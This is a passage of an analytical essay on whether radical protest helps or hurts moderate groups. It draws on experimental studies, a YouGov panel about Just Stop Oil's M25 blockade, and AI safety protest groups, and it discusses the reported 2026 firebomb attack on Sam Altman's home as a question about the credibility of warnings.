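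Only the radical group's tactics reliably changed support for the moderate group. A group that wanted to end all use of animals lost a great deal of support, but people supported the moderate group about as much as they did after reading about a group with modest aims. This matters for warnings of catastrophe because the organisations that give them often combine drastic demands with peaceful methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, and its methods are peaceful ones such as writing books. If the result applies here too, its demands might reduce its own support without making more cautious groups look better or worse.

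There are two reasons for caution. Participants read about the groups one after the other, which encourages comparison, and Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this favours a positive effect. The researchers also measured support, but a group that gives a warning needs to be believed. Someone can prefer a moderate group to a militant one and still think both are wrong about the danger.

### Just Stop Oil on the M25

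*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that used disruptive but non-violent protest, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The pollster YouGov surveyed a representative sample of adults just before the protests, and 1,415 of them answered again afterwards. The study compared Just Stop Oil with Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity.

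Social Change Lab, the research group that commissioned the surveys, had earlier reported that the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. For each extra point of awareness, support rose by 0.09 points and identification with the charity by 0.14.

That association can explain only part of the rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil went up by 0.21 points, which at 0.09 per point gives

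0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02

points of extra support, and average support actually rose by 0.06. So even if the protests caused the whole association, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil would account for about a third of the increase. The UN climate conference took place over the same fortnight and may account for some of the rest.

Social Change Lab thinks the conference cannot explain the association itself, because people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies. That is a fair reply, but it is also bad news for the protesters, because people seem to have come to like the charity more without being any more persuaded of what it was asking for. If anything, greater awareness went with slightly less support for climate policies, though this could be chance.

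### AI's protest groups and the attack on Sam Altman's home

AI also has a protest movement, but a much smaller one. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, holds lawful demonstrations for an international pause in building the most powerful systems. Stop AI, based around San Francisco, wants a permanent ban on AI that could outperform humans. Police have arrested its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Both groups reject violence.

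On 10 April 2026 somebody attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a firebomb. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police accused a man from Texas and were investigating whether a young woman had helped him. New details about his mental health emerged at his court appearance in July, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that violent threats against AI companies were increasing by then.

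An OpenAI executive linked the attack to "doomer" rhetoric. AI safety groups condemned the attack. It is reasonable to ask whether telling people that a company may kill everyone makes violence against its staff more likely, but one attack is too little evidence to tell, particularly when the motives of the accused are unclear. Whether the warnings make violence more likely also has no bearing on whether they are true.

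Simpson and colleagues would expect both responses. They suggest that moderates gain most from militants when the moderates publicly distance themselves, and that the gain could shrink or become a loss if opponents persuade the public that the two are one group. The word "doomer" suits that purpose because it covers a Nobel laureate who signs a statement, a volunteer with a placard and a man with a petrol bomb.

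The same distinction may explain why an arrested scientist lowered trust in her field while stone-throwers raised support for a separate climate group. Thürmer and colleagues asked people about a category that included the activist, whereas Simpson and colleagues asked about a different organisation with its own name and methods. How one AI safety group's militancy affects the credibility of others may therefore depend largely on whether the public sees them as one camp or several.

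The public may well see AI safety groups as a single movement at present, since few people could tell PauseAI from the Center for AI Safety. British adults could easily compare Friends of the Earth with Just Stop Oil, because the former had been campaigning for half a century and about 92% of them said they had heard of the latter after its motorway protests. Social Change Lab suggests that radicals may help moderates most in large movements, where the two are clearly different. The research also looked at stone-throwing and blocked roads, which are much less serious than an attack on someone's home.

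No published study appears to have measured how protest or violence affects the credibility of AI safety organisations. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by having each participant read an article about a peaceful march, a blockade or the firebombing, then showing everyone the same warning from a moderate group and asking how much they believe it.

The available polls are a poor substitute for a direct measure of credibility. Quinnipiac asked Americans about AI's effect on their daily lives, and their answers were much the same before and after the attack. Jacob Coxon's warning reached a huge audience five months after the attack, so the attack did not stop people from listening. But Coxon had just left a leading AI company, so his reception is little evidence of how people would receive a campaign group they had never heard of.
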